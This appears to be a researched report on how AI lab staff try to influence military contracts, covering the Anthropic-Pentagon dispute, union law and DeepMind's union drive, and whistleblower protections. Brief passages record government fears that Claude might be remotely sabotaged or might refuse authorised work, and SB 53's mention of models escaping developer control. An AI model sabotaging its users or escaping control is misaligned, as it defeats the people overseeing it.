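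OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce because it would run the models on cloud servers with its own safety systems, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work alongside the government. It also said the contract referred to the laws and policies in force at the time, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. The argument about enforcement has some force, because Anthropic's limits were only written terms. According to the California court, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude.

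Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal, and The Decoder reports that so many customers switched from ChatGPT to Claude that Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store. On 2 March, Sam Altman published an amendment to the deal in a message he had first written for staff. It barred the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home, including by tracking them with personal data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman admitted the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

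The clause on commercial data was an improvement, since American agencies can buy information that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The word "intentionally" is more open to dispute, because an agency may gather Americans' messages while looking for those of foreigners.

Outsiders still can't be sure what OpenAI agreed to, and presumably neither can most of its engineers. In September The Intercept (2026) published a document in which the Pentagon asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom decline a request. OpenAI said this came from an earlier draft and that the Pentagon had removed the wording at OpenAI's request. The Intercept had asked the government only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was labeled a draft.

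The engineers with clearances may have more leverage over the agreement than Caitlin Kalinowski had when she resigned over it, because OpenAI has promised the customer their continued work. But OpenAI needs only enough cleared engineers to do that work, and it can choose people who support the agreement.

### Google's agreement

In April, more than 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. Their request went well beyond the two limits in the February letter and came after OpenAI had signed a deal with the Pentagon. Google still made its own classified deal.

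Google had already explained why it wanted military customers. When it won its $200m contract in 2025, it said its AI would help the Pentagon "address defense challenges" and work more efficiently. Earlier that year, Demis Hassabis had cited geopolitics to defend dropping the weapons pledge.

A DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) in May that an open letter to management against military uses had about 1,000 signatures. Several thousand people had signed the Project Maven petition in 2018, when Google was much smaller. The drop may be partly due to practical obstacles. Another person Fortune interviewed said that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder.

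### The court cases

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. The first, in California, challenged the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced on social media and the Pentagon's use of a 2010 law meant to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. Judge Rita Lin suspended these measures on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August.

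The Pentagon's security argument came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California showed that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models and argued instead that it didn't trust the company, partly because of Anthropic's statements to the press. Judge Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that on 4 March, two days after writing the memo, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here".

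The Washington case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority decided that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear is more plausible than the fear of remote sabotage, since Anthropic does train its models to decline some requests. But the same could be true of any lab's model, and the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it.

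On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

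Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. It had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, and in September officials were preparing to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Some agencies were less hostile. In April, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

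Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, so even a complete victory in court would remove the extra punishment for refusing but wouldn't restore the contract.

### Which game the companies were in

OpenAI's decision is the best evidence that the two companies faced more than an assurance game. Amodei had publicly refused the day before, so OpenAI's managers knew Anthropic's position. If it had been only an assurance game, OpenAI should have refused too. Instead it accepted, as a company would in a prisoner's dilemma.

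But the Pentagon had other possible suppliers. OpenAI's managers might have preferred a joint refusal but still expected Google or xAI to break it. Suppose refusing is worthwhile only if all three of the other companies refuse, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all three refuse is 0.8³, or about 51%, barely above the one half needed in the assurance game. If each has a 70% chance, the combined chance falls to 34%, and OpenAI should accept. The open letter could do little to raise these chances, because its signers came from only two of the four companies.

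OpenAI would also dispute that it simply accepted the Pentagon's terms. It says it protected the same limits by other means, and its request that the Pentagon offer every lab the same terms is hard to explain if it only wanted the business for itself. Still, it agreed to the central phrase that Anthropic had refused, and by signing it gave the Pentagon a replacement when Anthropic most needed the other companies to hold out. The threatened penalty had also made refusal far more damaging. By the evening of 27 February the companies were probably in something close to a prisoner's dilemma, even if some leaders had first wanted a joint refusal.

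Google's decision says much less about the game. Once a rival has accepted, accepting is the better choice in both games.

The staff campaign didn't persuade either company to turn the Pentagon down. It probably helped win OpenAI's amendment, since Altman addressed his explanation to employees first, but OpenAI was also losing customers, and nobody can separate the effects of the two pressures. To get a joint refusal, employees would have needed commitments from all the main suppliers, or enough people ready to resign to make signing more damaging to the companies than refusing. They had three days to organise this, between Hegseth's ultimatum and OpenAI's deal.

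## Unions and bargaining over how work is used

The joint letter of February 2026 gave managers at Google and OpenAI a reason to listen to their staff, but it did not oblige them to reply. A recognised union would have more leverage. An employer recognises a union when it accepts that the union bargains for a defined group of staff, called the bargaining unit. Employers can do this voluntarily, and American and British law can both compel them to if enough of the staff want a union. No frontier lab had recognised a union by early December 2026, but staff at Google DeepMind in London were trying to get one recognised.

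### What recognition adds to a petition

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act, which governs most private employers, requires an employer that has recognised a union to negotiate in good faith over pay, hours and other terms of employment. The employer generally can't change those terms on its own while talks continue, but the Act expressly does not require it to make concessions. If the two sides sign a contract, either can enforce it in court.

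If Google's pledge against weapons had been part of an American union contract, Google would have needed the union's consent to delete it. But the protection would have ended with the contract, typically after about three years, and the union would have had to win it again.

British agreements are weaker because the law presumes that they are not meant to be legally binding unless they say so in writing. Terms such as pay usually still become part of each worker's own contract, so the worker can sue over them. A right of refusal would also fit quite easily into an individual contract. To enforce a promise to set up an ethics board, which would not fit into one, a union would have to persuade the employer to make the agreement itself binding.

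Unions also reduce the free-rider problem. Recognition ballots are secret, whereas signing a petition may reveal an engineer's views to her manager. An American employer also can't buy off the few engineers who are hardest to replace, because it may not make separate deals with people in the bargaining unit unless the union allows it. Researchers who earn several million dollars a year might dislike that rule, but it need not hold down their pay. Unions in American professional sport, for example, negotiate a minimum salary and let individual players bargain for more.

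Few people in computing have tried any of this. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites official figures showing that 3.7% of US workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to a union, compared with about 10% of all US workers. The 3.7% figure is higher than the 1.3% for professional and technical services, probably because it also includes people who write software for governments, schools and other more unionised employers.

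### Who can bargain in the United States, and about what

The US National Labor Relations Act excludes from its protections two groups who are especially important at an AI lab. The first is supervisors, defined as people who, whatever their job title, use independent judgement in exercising powers such as hiring, disciplining, assigning or directing other employees. In 2006 the National Labor Relations Board, which runs union elections, ruled that some permanent charge nurses at a Michigan hospital were supervisors because they assigned colleagues to patients. A lab could make the same argument about a senior researcher who assigns colleagues to experiments.

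The Supreme Court has also excluded managerial employees, who make company policy or have real discretion in carrying it out. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), it ruled five to four that a university's professors were managers because in practice they decided what to teach, how to grade and whom to admit. The Court noted that engineers who lead project teams normally count as employees, so most technical staff at a lab could probably unionise. But engineers who won real authority over which models their lab released would start to look like Yeshiva's professors, and the lab could argue that they had lost their right to unionise.

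The law also limits what a union can insist on discussing. In *NLRB v. Wooster Division of Borg-Warner Corp.* (1958), a manufacturer refused to sign any contract unless the union agreed to let all employees vote on the company's final offer before a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that the company could ask for this clause but couldn't make it a condition of signing, because the clause didn't concern terms of employment. Lawyers have since divided bargaining topics into mandatory ones, which the employer must discuss, and permissive ones, which either side may raise and the other may ignore. A union that strikes to win a permissive term breaks its duty to bargain.

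*First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981) makes it very hard to treat the choice of customers as a mandatory subject of bargaining. A cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home over a fee dispute and dismissed its 35 employees there. Their union wanted to bargain over the decision. The Court ruled that the company had to bargain only over the effects, such as severance pay. It also listed "product type and design" among the decisions too remote from employment to require bargaining. Engineers whose jobs are safe have an even weaker claim to bargain over which customers their company takes on, since the cleaners had no right to bargain over a decision that eliminated their jobs.

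Two years earlier, the same court had made Ford bargain over the prices in its factory canteens and vending machines. An American union can therefore require an employer to bargain over workplace food prices, but not over whether to sell to an army.

A right to refuse assignments has better prospects than a ban on military customers because it governs who does which work and what managers may punish, so an employer would probably have to discuss it. The union could also demand talks about how a military contract affects staff, for example whether they must apply for security clearances.

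### How a British union wins recognition

In Britain, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent tribunal, can order an employer to recognise a union. Its guide to applications received since 30 October 2026, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out a long procedure:

1. The union writes to the employer and names the group it wants to represent. The employer has 10 working days to answer. If it refuses but offers to negotiate, the two sides get another 20 working days, or longer if both agree.
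2. If they reach no agreement, the union can apply to the CAC. A panel of three has 10 working days to decide whether to accept the application. At least 10% of the proposed unit must already belong to the union.
3. The two sides have 20 working days to agree who belongs in the unit. If they can't, the panel decides, and its first concern must be whether the unit is compatible with effective management.
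4. If most of the unit are union members, the panel normally recognises the union without a vote. Otherwise it orders a secret ballot.
5. If the union wins, the two sides try to agree how they will bargain. If they fail even with the CAC's help, the panel imposes a procedure that the courts can enforce.

The panel can extend most of these deadlines. Only people who were in the unit on the day of the application can vote, so an employer can't dilute the union's support by hiring. Once the panel has accepted an application, managers may not try to influence the result by threatening, dismissing or paying staff. If they persist after an order to stop, the panel can penalise the employer by recognising the union.

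A union now needs only a majority of the votes cast. Until 6 April 2026, its supporters also had to make up at least 40% of the whole unit, according to an official notice, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. If 600 people vote in a unit of 1,200, the union now needs 301 votes in favour instead of 480. A union that loses must wait three years before it can apply again for the same unit.

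The reform left the most important limit in place. Under the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, the CAC can compel bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays, though an employer may agree to discuss more. When recognition is voluntary, the same Act treats discipline and the allocation of work as ordinary subjects for bargaining, and a right to refuse work involves both. The limit also restricts what a union can find out, because a recognised union can demand only the information it needs for the subjects it bargains over. A union with rights over pay alone couldn't use this power to see a military contract. The employer can also withhold information whose disclosure would harm national security.

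| Demand | United States | Britain, if the CAC orders recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | The employer must bargain | The employer must bargain |
| A right to refuse projects | The employer probably must bargain | Only if the employer agrees to |
| Rules on security clearances for staff | The employer probably must bargain | Only if the employer agrees to |
| An independent ethics body | The employer can probably decline | Only if the employer agrees to |
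| An end to military contracts | The employer can decline | Only if the employer agrees to |

British strike law is a little more permissive. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup Final to South Africa, because of apartheid. In *BBC v Hearn* the Court of Appeal blocked the action because the union objected to the audience, not to its members' terms of employment. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union might have had a lawful dispute if it had first asked for a contract clause excusing members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused. A judge in the House of Lords warned in 1982 that demanding a clause doesn't by itself turn a quarrel into an employment dispute. Even so, a demand for the right to refuse certain work may give engineers lawful grounds to strike where a demand to drop a customer would not.

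### The campaign at Google DeepMind

The campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge against weapons, and became public in May 2026, a week after news of Google's classified deal with the Pentagon. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, and asked Google to recognise the CWU and Unite, one of Britain's largest unions, as their joint representatives. DeepMind's staff as a whole did not vote (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*), so the figure does not show how popular the union was among other employees.

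Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists four demands. The organisers wanted Google to:

- stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI
- restore the pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance
- create an independent body to oversee ethics
- let individuals refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project

The first demand goes further than a ban on harmful uses. One employee argued that even administrative help made what they called Israel's genocide of Palestinians cheaper and faster. The organisers also raised the possibility of "research strikes", in which staff would refuse to do work that improves Google's main AI products.

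Google refused recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, a publicly funded conciliation service. A Google spokesperson told the AFP news agency that the company had declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Those are the three subjects in the statute, and none was among the demands. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) noted that the offer opened the 20-day negotiation period, which delayed any application to the CAC. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) welcomed the talks and predicted a staff ballot within months.

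The first meeting took place on 1 July, after the basic 20 days would have run out. Khalili (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start* that DeepMind sent human resources staff and no senior executives. An employee read out a letter from colleagues accusing Google of closing or altering internal chat groups, preventing staff from replying to company messages about the union, and reprimanding people who got round the restrictions. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, called the meeting a waste of time. DeepMind denied that talks had stalled and said the first step was to define whom the unions wanted to represent. Even if the letter was accurate, the special rules against unfair practices didn't yet apply, because they start only when the CAC accepts an application.

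Further meetings brought no agreement, and on 12 November the two unions applied to the CAC. In Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting, Chadfield complains that managers treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who didn't. The organisers told all British staff by email the same day that they wanted collective bargaining and "a say in how AI is developed and deployed".

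The application would cover roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, according to Bot Mutiny, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the London office. The unions therefore needed 100 to 120 members in the unit for the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) to accept the application. Most applications pass this stage, according to the CAC's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). Settling who belongs in the unit may be harder. British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, are organising through the same branch of the CWU. They needed a CAC hearing because they and their employer disagreed over whether to include managers, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). If the DeepMind dispute uses the full time allowed at each stage, the ballot may not happen until about February 2027.

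Google has meanwhile let a third union, Prospect, into its British offices. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reported in November that Prospect would be able to recruit there, including at King's Cross in London, after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces. Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, describes a deal that lets Prospect talk to employees across the country. Google has not recognised Prospect, which matters to the CWU and Unite because the CAC generally can't accept an application if the employer already recognises another union for even one person in the unit.

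By 1 December the two sides were arguing about the scope of bargaining. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind's lawyers say staff could negotiate over pay, hours and holidays but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. The lawyers are right about what the CAC can order, but Google could still choose to discuss the other demands.

Statutory recognition could still help the organisers by giving them something to trade. Suppose the union could win a rise of £10,000 for each of 1,000 staff, costing Google £10m a year, and a right of refusal would cost Google £4m a year in delays and reassigned work. Google would save £1m a year by granting the right along with a rise of only £5,000. Staff would also be better off if the right was worth more than £5,000 a year to each of them. But if they wanted Google to give up a contract that earned it £200m a year, they would have to offer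 savings of £200,000 each a year.

Even the smaller trade, giving up a pay rise for a clause few members expect to use, depends on what most members want. Some will have joined over military work and others over pay or job security, so a union that made this trade might not stay popular. Unite also represents many workers at British arms manufacturers and has campaigned for defence orders that protect their jobs, so it may not want to oppose military work in general.

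The people Steinhorn interviewed for her article, which is sympathetic to the campaign, generally believe that the London staff have unusual leverage. They are hard to replace, and DeepMind worries so much about losing people that it hasn't made lay-offs in years. One of her sources, the researcher Sofia Liguori, had helped with the union drive but resigned over military contracts and published her employment agreement, which included a lifetime ban on disparaging the company. The bad publicity may have made managers more cautious with the organisers, in which case her resignation gave her former colleagues a stronger voice.

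Other employees were less confident. Some told Nolan that lay-offs across the industry and heavy spending on AI had weakened their position since 2018, and said they hoped a union would restore it. DeepMind also has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe, so Google could move some work away from a British union. The organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy their campaign, which would leave fewer rivals able to take advantage of a dispute in London.

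### What other technical unions have won

Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, already had well-established unions when it began cutting jobs in the 1970s. About half of its work was military. Shop stewards, the unions' workplace representatives, formed a joint committee across its factories and asked their members what else they could make with the same skills and machines. Their plan, published in January 1976, proposed about 150 products, including heat pumps, kidney machines and a vehicle for both roads and railways.

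Managers rejected the plan and refused to negotiate with the committee, which spanned several unions rather than following their official structure. The company dismissed Mike Cooley, an engineer and one of the plan's leading authors, in 1981. The workers had gone well beyond a veto by working out what the company could build instead of weapons. But they wanted to bargain over products, which neither the law nor their existing agreements required the company to do.

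Boeing's engineers had more success with a narrower aim, better pay and benefits. In February 2000 about 17,000 engineers and technical staff went on strike for 40 days after the company offered them no bonus, though it had recently given its machinists one. Boeing soon fell behind on deliveries, partly because federal rules required approved engineers to check its aircraft. It agreed to guaranteed pay rises and bonuses of up to $2,500, and dropped a plan to make staff contribute to their health insurance premiums. Many strikers also complained that managers had put costs ahead of engineering since a merger in 1997, but the settlement gave them no say in how Boeing designed its planes.

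The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees in the United States formed in 2021, chose to work without recognition. It started with little more than 200 members and admits contractors as well as Google's own staff. Because it has never had to win a majority vote among Google's employees, it could campaign on ethics from the start, but Google has no duty to bargain with it. The union has negotiated agreements for some of Google's contractors, as Khalili notes, but it has no contract covering the engineers who build Google's AI.

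Unions have recently begun to win contract terms on AI, though mostly on how employers use it at work. In June 2025 about 300 quality testers at ZeniMax, a video-game company owned by Microsoft, approved a contract that raised their pay by 13.5%. The contract also requires the company to tell the union when AI may affect members' work, and to bargain over the effects if asked. Microsoft had promised not to resist the union, an advantage that DeepMind's organisers lack.

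| Case | Terms on pay or conditions | Terms on how others use the work |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas Aerospace plan, 1976 | None from the plan | None |
| Boeing strike, 2000 | Pay rises, bonuses and protected health benefits | None |
| Alphabet Workers Union, since 2021 | Agreements for some contractors | None |
| ZeniMax contract, 2025 | Pay rises, and notice and bargaining when AI affects jobs | None |

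Union members have occasionally controlled how a customer used their work without a written contract term allowing it. In March 1974 Bob Fulton, an inspector at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to handle engines from the Chilean air force's Hawker Hunter jets. Hawker Hunters had bombed the presidential palace during General Pinochet's coup six months earlier. Fulton's colleagues and their union supported him, and engines sat in crates at the factory until 1978, when someone took them away at night. Rolls-Royce couldn't easily find anyone else at a unionised plant to do the work, and the air force couldn't fly the jets without engines. DeepMind's staff could withhold only the next model, and a customer could keep using the one it already runs.

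## The right to speak about what a company is doing

Engineers who can't stop their company from selling to a customer may still be able to tell the public about the sale. Microsoft restricted Unit 8200's access to its services after a newspaper report based partly on leaks from inside the company. But the contracts engineers sign can make speaking out very risky, and the law removes only some of that risk.

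### Secrets, criticism and whistleblowing

Suppose an engineer learns that her lab released a model without running a safety test it had publicly promised. She has a copy of the internal test log, which shows that the test was not run.

A confidentiality clause forbids an engineer to reveal the company's private information, so she may not give an internal log to a reporter. She could still write that the company is careless if she relied only on public information. Nearly every technology company uses such clauses, with good reason, since leaks can help competitors copy a training recipe or criminals exploit a security flaw.

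A non-disparagement clause forbids an engineer to criticise the company, sometimes even after she leaves. It would stop her from publishing an article that called the lab careless, even if everything in it was public and true. Truth is generally no defence to a claim that she broke the clause, as it would be to a libel claim.

Whistleblower protection is a legal right to report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain people, even if a contract forbids it. It might let her send the log to a regulator and win compensation if the lab fired her for it. Since 2016, for example, American federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected breach of the law. But such protection may not cover her, because breaking a public promise may not be illegal.

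Non-disparagement clauses also weaken engineers' bargaining power, because an engineer who has given up the right to criticise can only threaten to leave quietly.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees choose between criticising the company and keeping money they had already earned. It paid staff partly in units that gave them a share of future profits and vested, or became theirs, over several years. Under the documents of the holding company that administered the units, departing employees who did not sign a general release within 60 days could lose even their vested units. The release contained a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI and a ban on revealing that the promise existed.

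The papers also let OpenAI exclude former employees from the occasional sales in which staff could sell units to investors. The units could not be traded on a stock exchange, so a former employee excluded from these sales might never turn hers into cash.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, which put his vested equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts that equity at nearly $2m. He said it was about 85% of his family's wealth. He took the risk alone, although everyone who left later would benefit if the company dropped the requirement.

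The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May, a few days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published the holding company's documents, which included the power to cancel equity and which Altman had signed in April 2023. He may not have read them closely, but OpenAI had been using the threat of cancelling equity, and had given some departing employees only seven days to agree to the terms.

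Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return, but not from their duty of confidentiality. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

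OpenAI backed down because of publicity, before any court had ruled on the agreements. Keeping the clause had also become a disadvantage, because anyone weighing a job offer from OpenAI would value its units less after learning that the company might cancel them, and current staff had the same reason to worry about their own. OpenAI gave up little by dropping the clause, as Google had with its concession on forced arbitration.

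In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had also made staff give up rewards for whistleblowing and seek permission before giving information to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

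### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 withheld their names. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, ordinary whistleblower laws protected people who reported illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signatories weren't yet illegal. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

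1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will provide an anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns about risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise these concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
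4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle requires the most of a company. The signatories accepted that staff should start with an adequate anonymous channel if one exists, but somebody has to judge whether it has failed. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish article about a later dispute at Google, notes that criticising an employer doesn't make someone an impartial judge. An employee may misjudge a risk or not know the full business context, and she can't take back a published secret. Managers aren't impartial judges of their own complaints channel either, so the letter's request for an independent organisation was sensible.

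Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the discrimination. Employees who can't tell whether the company retaliated may keep quiet in case it did.

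### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind over Google's military contracts, though she had done no military work there. She joined in 2023 and studied how AI could route electricity through the grid more efficiently. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that she came to see this work as "building the nice face of the devil". After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then shared news articles on internal channels. She said Google deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing a rule against aggressive language.

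*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind engineer used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced its classified agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026. She resigned on 20 October and gave an interview to the BBC, although her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life.

Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces part of the BBC's report, in which she argued that "talking about facts is not criticizing". A court might disagree, since a non-disparagement clause can cover true statements that harm a company's reputation. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to be fired, but that "being sued by Google is different".

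Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, had resigned earlier that month over Google's military work. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), the two departures led British colleagues to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined an internal discussion of it, and a few compared it to George Orwell's *1984* (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). One employee told the Washington Post that the clause's purpose was "to basically intimidate people" if Google couldn't enforce it.

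Google made different concessions to different groups, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarises the Post's report of 3 November.

| Group | What Google conceded | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | It removed the ban on criticism after they leave | The ban while they work there |
| Former staff | An executive said the company does not enforce the ban against them | The clause in the contracts they signed |
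| Current staff | No change to their contracts, though the executive's assurance should cover them once they leave | The ban while they work there, and the lifetime wording |

Google described the change for new hires as recent, so the change may predate the protest. Current staff want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts too. They have a point, because a later executive might go back on a promise not to enforce it. Under English law, a former employee who criticised Google in reliance on the promise would probably have a good defence if the company sued her. But companies can often withdraw such a promise for the future by giving reasonable notice, whereas they can't revive a deleted clause without the employee's agreement.

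The clause could deter people even if Google never meant to sue. In the Ette Media interview *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), Liguori distinguished between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". She tested the real boundaries by speaking, and within about two weeks her former colleagues knew much more about the risk they faced. Google has not published how many staff have the clause in their contracts.

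### What whistleblower laws cover

Lawmakers have begun to write whistleblower protections specifically for people who work on AI. California's took effect in January 2026 as part of SB 53, a law on frontier AI. The US Congress has been considering an AI Whistleblower Protection Act since May 2025. The European Union extended its general whistleblower rules to its AI Act in August 2026, and Britain relies on a 1998 law that covers all industries.

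| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can investigate |
| Federal bill (not law) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, and serious dangers the company hasn't dealt with | Regulators, Congress, or managers |
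| EU rules | Current and former workers, and contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or an official body, and the public in limited circumstances |
| UK protected disclosures | Most workers, including those who have left | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to health, safety or the environment | The employer or a listed regulator, and the press under stricter conditions |

SB 53 applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the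 person who used it.

An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted in the same way without the report. This makes retaliation much easier to establish. But the new protection covers only employees who manage safety risks as part of their job, and most engineers who build the models don't. An older California law still protects any employee who reports illegal conduct to the authorities.

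The federal bill would protect many more people. It covers "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law forbids them, and employees could not sign away their rights under it. The bill has supporters in both parties in Congress, but in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging lawmakers to strengthen and pass the proposals. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, and none had reached the full House by mid-September.

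In the EU, a worker who reasonably believes that a company is breaking the AI Act can report it internally or go straight to the authorities. She can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, if the public faces imminent danger, or if an official report would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. A confidentiality or non-disparagement clause can't take these rights away.

British law also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. The clause at DeepMind therefore couldn't lawfully stop someone from reporting a danger to a suitable regulator, although it might still stop her from writing a newspaper column about Google's values. A worker whose employer dismisses her for a protected disclosure can claim unlimited compensation, even if she had only just started the job.

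### Objecting to a lawful military use

These laws are hardest to apply when the engineer objects to something legal. Suppose a defence ministry uses a lab's model to help select targets. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose", as Google's agreement with the Pentagon does, and every strike complies with the law. An engineer who trained the model thinks no machine should help decide whom to kill. She wants to say so in a newspaper and reveal that her company can't see how the ministry uses the model.

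SB 53 almost certainly wouldn't help her. She doesn't manage safety risks, a newspaper isn't one of the permitted channels, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The federal bill wouldn't cover the newspaper article, but it might cover a report to Congress if she could point to a specific danger, such as a high rate of mistaken targets. The government would reply that the system protects national security.

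The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so an engineer who works on one would probably have no breach of the Act to report. The general-purpose model that the system is built on might still be covered, but she would have to show that the company had broken one of the Act's rules for such models.

The British law gives her the best chance, because it covers dangers to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger is legal and arises abroad. Evidence that the system mistakes civilians for soldiers might qualify, but her belief that machines shouldn't choose targets would not, because the law protects the disclosure of information, not opinion. To be protected if she went to the press, she would usually need to have told her employer first or have good reason to fear retaliation, and a tribunal would have to find her choice reasonable. She would lose the protection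 if the disclosure was a crime, as it might be if the information was classified.

Other laws could protect an engineer's opinions. British equality law covers serious philosophical beliefs, and in 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled for a school employee dismissed over Facebook posts about sex education and gender. The court held that an employer that dismisses someone for expressing a protected belief must show that dismissal was proportionate. An engineer with a firm belief that autonomous weapons are wrong could try the same argument. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, which might protect her if she campaigned in her own time for a ban on such weapons. It is less clear whether it would protect her if she attacked her own employer's contract.

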